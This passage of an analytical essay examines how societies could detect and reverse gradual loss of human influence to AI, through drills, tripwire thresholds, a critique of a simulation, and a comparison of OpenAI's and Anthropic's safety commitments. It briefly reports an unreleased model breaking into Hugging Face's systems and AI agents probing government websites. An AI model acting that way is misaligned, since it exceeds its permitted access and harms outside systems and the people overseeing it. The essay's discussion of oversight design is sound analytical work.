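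A team funded to work without AI will lose its skills and make a poor comparison if it gets only easy or unimportant cases. The ministry should instead assign it, say, 5% of regulations at random, so that it keeps practising on real work and differs from the AI-assisted teams in little besides its lack of AI. Its members would still read AI-written research unless the ministry also paid for alternatives. Citizens whose regulations were delayed would reasonably ask why they had to wait longer. Political support for the team is likely to be weakest when AI has worked well for years, which is also when the comparison would be most informative.

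### Being able to go back

A country can notice a loss without being able to reverse it, as when the last speakers of a language die and leave good recordings. It can also miss a loss that it could reverse within months. Most measures in this field concern whether people notice a loss, but the reversibility test that Moon and Boudreaux recommend concerns whether they could reverse it. To keep that ability, they say, an organisation would have to maintain human expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and the arrangements through which people deliberate.

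Expertise is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a ministry needs 160 officials who can write regulations unaided, and each remaining one can train three more in two years. The number then quadruples every two years, so a ministry with 10 such officials needs four years to recover, and a ministry with only one needs eight. If none remain, the ministry has to relearn the craft from old files, and nobody knows how long that would take. These figures are invented, and relying on one teacher is risky, but they suggest that a small reserve of people is worth far more than its size implies. They also suggest that a ministry could lose many of its experts before recovery became much slower. Counting experts may therefore raise the alarm too early, while testing current output may not reveal the problem until it is too late.

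A reversibility test should therefore switch AI off for longer than staff can postpone their difficult work, and it should include training some newcomers to see whether the remaining experts can still teach. The staff should also have to settle a real disagreement, because a team may be able to write any regulation it is asked for but have forgotten how to decide which one to write without an AI-written list of options. The University of Calgary has designed a trial that might help show whether people can stick to a decision to do without AI. In *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, participants pass through one period in which they can bypass a block on AI and another in which they can't. If they manage well under the strict block but keep bypassing the other one, they can do without AI but may not be able to keep to that decision.

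Institutions could be in the same position for reasons other than willpower. A ministry might pass every drill and still be unable to give up AI, because rival governments kept theirs or because the firms that supply it had enough influence to prevent it. Moon and Boudreaux mention theories on which people could lose both the skills and the political standing to reclaim decisions. No drill can fully test that standing, since everyone taking part knows that AI will be back when the drill ends, so the people who profit from it have no reason to resist.

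## Setting thresholds before the change happens

A drill can show that a ministry's officials have become worse at writing regulations without AI, but somebody still has to decide whether the decline is bad enough to act on. If they decide after ten years of slow decline, they may think the present level is normal. A tripwire is a threshold set in advance that triggers an agreed response when it is crossed. It avoids this problem because people make the judgement while they still hold the old standard. Their successors only have to check whether the loss has reached the threshold, just as Quinn's self-torturer would only have to read his dial if he had chosen a stopping point at the start.

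A tripwire also gives the people who set it power over those who come later. An official who joins in 2040 may know the history and be right that the old standard was too strict. So people should be able to change a tripwire, but only by an open decision.

### What people have to agree on

For a tripwire to work, people have to settle five things beforehand. The figures for the ministry are invented.

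| To settle | In the ministry | If nobody settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | The share of randomly chosen regulations that officials can draft acceptably without AI | Each side quotes the figure that suits it |
| The level | Below 70%, from a starting point of 90% | People compare each year with the last |
| Who reads it | The national audit office, every spring | The ministry marks its own work |
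| The response | No new handovers to AI, and training until the share is back above 80% | The figure appears in a report and nothing happens |
| Who may change it | Parliament, by a vote that takes effect two years later | The ministry lowers the level when it gets close |

The baseline could still move, because the auditors' standard for "acceptably" can drift too. To correct for this, they could mark some of the 2026 drafts again every year, much as V-Dem has its experts rate the same imaginary countries.

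### How early the alarm has to come

Suppose human influence falls by $d$ points a year and people can recover from a loss of up to $L$ points. It takes $M$ years for measurements to reveal that the loss has crossed the tripwire, and another $R$ years for the response to stop the decline. If the tripwire sits at a loss of $T$ points, people will have lost $T + d(M+R)$ points by the time the decline stops. That total must not exceed $L$, so

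$$T \le L - d(M+R).$$

With $L = 50$, $d = 4$, $M = 1$ and $R = 6$, the tripwire must be set at a loss of 22 points or less. If people waited until they had lost 30 points, they would have lost 58 by the time the decline stopped, which is too late.

Six years is not an especially pessimistic guess for $R$. The European Union proposed its AI Act in early 2021, adopted it in 2024 and has since delayed some of its key rules, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post summarising *New York Times* reporting. A British member of parliament told the newspaper that governments think in years, not weeks or months.

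Nobody knows $L$, and the formula is very sensitive to it. If the point of no return might come after a loss of only 30 points, the tripwire has to be set at 2. Any real index of influence would probably vary by more than 2 points from year to year. Suppose its random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. A tripwire at 22 would almost never raise a false alarm, but a tripwire at 2 would raise one in about a quarter of the years in which nothing had changed. Over five such years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be roughly three in four.

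The usual way to avoid false alarms is to wait for a second reading, but that adds a year to $M$. The tripwire would then have to be set at −2, so the alarm would have to come before the loss began.

| Assumptions | $L$ | $d$ | $M+R$ | Highest safe tripwire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 50 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| Earlier point of no return | 30 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| The same, with a second reading | 30 | 4 | 8 | −2 |
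| The same, with one reading and a response in two years | 30 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| Original figures, with a loss twice as fast | 50 | 8 | 7 | −6 |

Uncertainty about the point of no return therefore causes false alarms. A tripwire set to be safe in the worst case goes off all the time, and people soon learn to ignore it. Fast AI progress makes a loss easier to notice, as the earlier model of the moving reference showed, but it can also leave no workable tripwire, as in the last row of the table.

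Each year cut from the response time $R$ raises the highest safe tripwire by $d$ points, and people can do much of the slow work early, such as drafting the law or training a reserve of officials. They could also use two tripwires. With $L = 30$, a first alarm at 2 points could start four years of fairly cheap preparation, and a second at 18 could start the expensive part, which takes two years. The decline would stop at 30, just in time, and most false alarms would lead only to some unnecessary preparation.

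### A simulation of the years left

Sahoo (2026) used a simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* to estimate how long different safeguards would delay the point of no return. In the scenario, governments already have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across nearly all mental work. They spend their money on visible crises and neglect prevention. People start to seem slow and expensive, so governments hand more decisions to AI, and the officials who could have challenged those decisions lose their skills or leave.

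Let $C_t$ be people's capacity to contest and change AI's recommendations in year $t$, and $D_t$ the share of decisions made without human deliberation. Then

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t),$$

where $U_t$ is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the loss from delegation, $\delta$, at 8% a year and the loss from disuse, $\alpha$, at 9%.

| Safeguards | Years until the loss is irreversible |
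|---|---|
| None | 18 ± 3 |
| Formal channels for challenging AI's decisions, and guaranteed attention to high-impact problems | 25 ± 4 |
| Separate, protected budgets for prevention | 38 ± 5 |
| All of Sahoo's proposed reforms, including compulsory human deliberation on major decisions | Beyond the usual policy horizon, with some recovery |

These numbers depend heavily on the two rates. When Sahoo lowers them to 3% and 2%, the unprotected case takes 40 to 50 years instead of 18, and when he raises both to 15%, it takes 8 to 12. The studies he cites for the rates report losses ranging from 5% a year to 20% a month, in settings as different as manufacturing and prison privatisation. One source for the rate of loss from disuse is an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is an odd basis for estimating how fast a ministry loses expertise.

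The results also depend on where the point of no return lies, and Sahoo gives no number for it. If both losses applied in full, capacity would shrink by 17% a year. It would drop below half in year 4 and below a tenth in year 13, and about 3.5% would be left after 18 years. Someone who thought recovery became impossible at half would therefore set a much earlier deadline than someone who put that point at a tenth.

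Sahoo says the endpoint is robust because some threshold appears in every scenario he tried, but the equation guarantees this. It has no term that lets capacity grow, so continued delegation must eventually push capacity below any threshold above zero. The recovery in his last scenario must come from something the equation leaves out, and a government would most want to know what that is.

He also checks the mechanism against American budgets and finds that inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. He says the 2007 figure was about 86% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year. Even if the figures were correct, they would mostly reflect choices that politicians made without AI.

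The simulation therefore can't be used to estimate how many years remain. Sahoo's more useful point is that safeguards weaken as people's capacity declines, because people have to run them. This means $R$ in the timing formula isn't constant. If a response took six years at first, plus one year for every 10 points already lost, the tripwire for $L = 50$ would have to be set at about 16 instead of 22.

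### A threshold that held and one that moved

AI companies have published thresholds since 2023, mostly for dangerous abilities such as helping someone build a weapon. They show how a company behaves when its own rule becomes hard to keep, though they don't measure human influence.

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, Axios reported in *OpenAI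 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimated that new monitoring would add about 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical level and set out stronger safeguards for its release. By mid-November, the company had released a model under the Astra name.

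OpenAI applied the threshold and accepted a delay, but it also had a fresh reason to be careful. During testing, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A threshold gives no protection unless someone checks whether it has been crossed. The company's second pause in three months was also a response to an incident, in which its AI agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

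Anthropic changed its rule instead. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company had committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with those protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which is missing from the version that took effect on 24 February 2026.

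According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them sing. A tripwire is likewise a commitment made before the temptation to break it arrives. An Anthropic executive argued that it made no sense to bind one company while its competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is serious, because a company that pauses alone might only hand the lead to a less careful one. It also reflects the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to defeat attempts to keep people in charge.

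Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for risk reports and external reviews. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked in the earlier version and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company had replaced firm commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, but he preferred an open retreat to a silent one. Nobody can know whether the old pledge would ever have led to a pause.

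Two cases can't establish a rule, but the difference in what the companies' commitments required is suggestive. OpenAI's threshold required a delay, after which it could still release the product. Anthropic's pledge could have required it to stop for as long as safety research took, while others continued.

### Moved, gamed or ignored

Officials who raise a threshold by 4 points every year will never detect a loss of 4 points a year. Each revision may seem sensible, but the threshold moves with the loss, as an unrecorded baseline would. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), published in July, was the ninth version in under three years and the fifth in 2026. Anthropic lists the past versions with their dates, which at least lets outsiders follow the changes. Many revisions may be improvements, because people learn what their first measures missed. Constantin reports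 that OpenAI's framework, most of it from 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. The rewritten framework may be stricter, but OpenAI will be both writing the rules and following them.

The United States has had a similar problem with a legal threshold. Congress limits how much the government may borrow, and since 1960 it has raised, extended or redefined the limit more than 70 times. Reporting the old measure beside the new one for some years can make such changes more visible. Readers can then see whether the loss has crossed the original tripwire but not its replacement, and ask why.

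People can also satisfy a measure without preserving what it is meant to track. If AI may draft no more than half of a ministry's regulations, an official can retype the first paragraph of each draft and count it as her own. Officials who must override at least 2% of AI's recommendations can reject a few recommendations that matter little. Gaming is harder when auditors choose the cases, arrive unannounced and test what officials can do. A ministry could still keep a small team in practice only to pass the audit, but that team would be useful for recovery.

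The last kind of failure is an alarm that nobody is required to act on. Parekh reports that two members of the US Congress drafted a bill in April 2026 to require safety tests for AI models, and that it had made no progress by late September. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face breach.

Nuclear treaties have done better at binding rivals, partly because each side could check the other's readings. For example, a 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet-designed missiles that looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. AI has no comparable test that experts on both sides would accept, and human influence is even harder to inspect. But limits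 can lapse even when the measurements are good. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Who has to prove what

OpenAI slowed down because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Some people who worry about gradual disempowerment would apply the same rule to handovers to AI in general. They argue that an absence of alarms shouldn't justify giving AI more to do if the instruments that would reveal a loss may themselves be failing. Sahoo, who holds a strong version of this view, thinks each step would look reasonable and people would see the loss only once it was irreversible. He therefore wants constitutional limits on delegation, even if they permanently reduce efficiency.

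Critics can answer that this makes the claim impossible to refute. If a falling index is taken as proof that people are losing influence, and a steady index only as proof that someone has broken the index, no result could count in favour of a handover. They can add that each year of delay also harms people by denying them things that would help, even if nobody can identify who was harmed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself. They point to resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers, and to bans on legal advice from AI.

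Those who want caution are right that a report of "no loss" can't justify a handover if the source would give that report in any case, but their opponents are right that it isn't evidence of a hidden loss either. The cautious side should therefore propose a test that could satisfy them. For example, both sides could agree in advance to have auditors add 50 invented losses of control to a copy of a ministry's files. If the monitoring finds at least 45 of them, a year with no reported losses will count as evidence that none occurred.

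The proof required for a handover should also depend on whether people can undo it. Suppose a year-long test would show for certain whether a proposed handover is harmful, but would cost €10 million in lost savings. If the harm would be permanent and as bad as losing €5 billion, the test is worth its cost whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.2%. If officials could reverse the harm for €20 million, the test is worth its cost only when that chance exceeds 50%. So a ministry could accept fairly weak evidence before letting AI sort its letters, but should want far better evidence before disbanding the last team that can write a regulation without AI. Critics will reply that nobody can show a risk to be below 0.2%, and that anyone can block a handover by calling it permanent. Drills that test whether people can take the work back would give both sides evidence about whether a handover is reversible.

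Kapoor and colleagues are founding a research organisation that will, among other things, measure whether AI can do open-ended AI research, because they want early warning of its effects. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, people may also lose influence more slowly than AI improves, which would lower $d$ and leave more time to respond. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

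Their two proposals could improve a tripwire more than a better index would. Reform could make governments respond faster, which lowers $R$, and resilience could let people recover from a deeper loss, which raises $L$. In the worst case above, the tripwire had to be at 2 points. If $L$ rose from 30 to 40 and $R$ fell from six years to three, it could be at 24.

Some reforms speed up an institution by removing people from it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, and they ask how to make testing faster. A regulator could do so by giving its experts better evidence sooner, or by letting AI decide which drugs are safe. Patients might get their medicines equally fast either way, but the second approach would leave the regulator without people who could refuse a drug for their own reasons.
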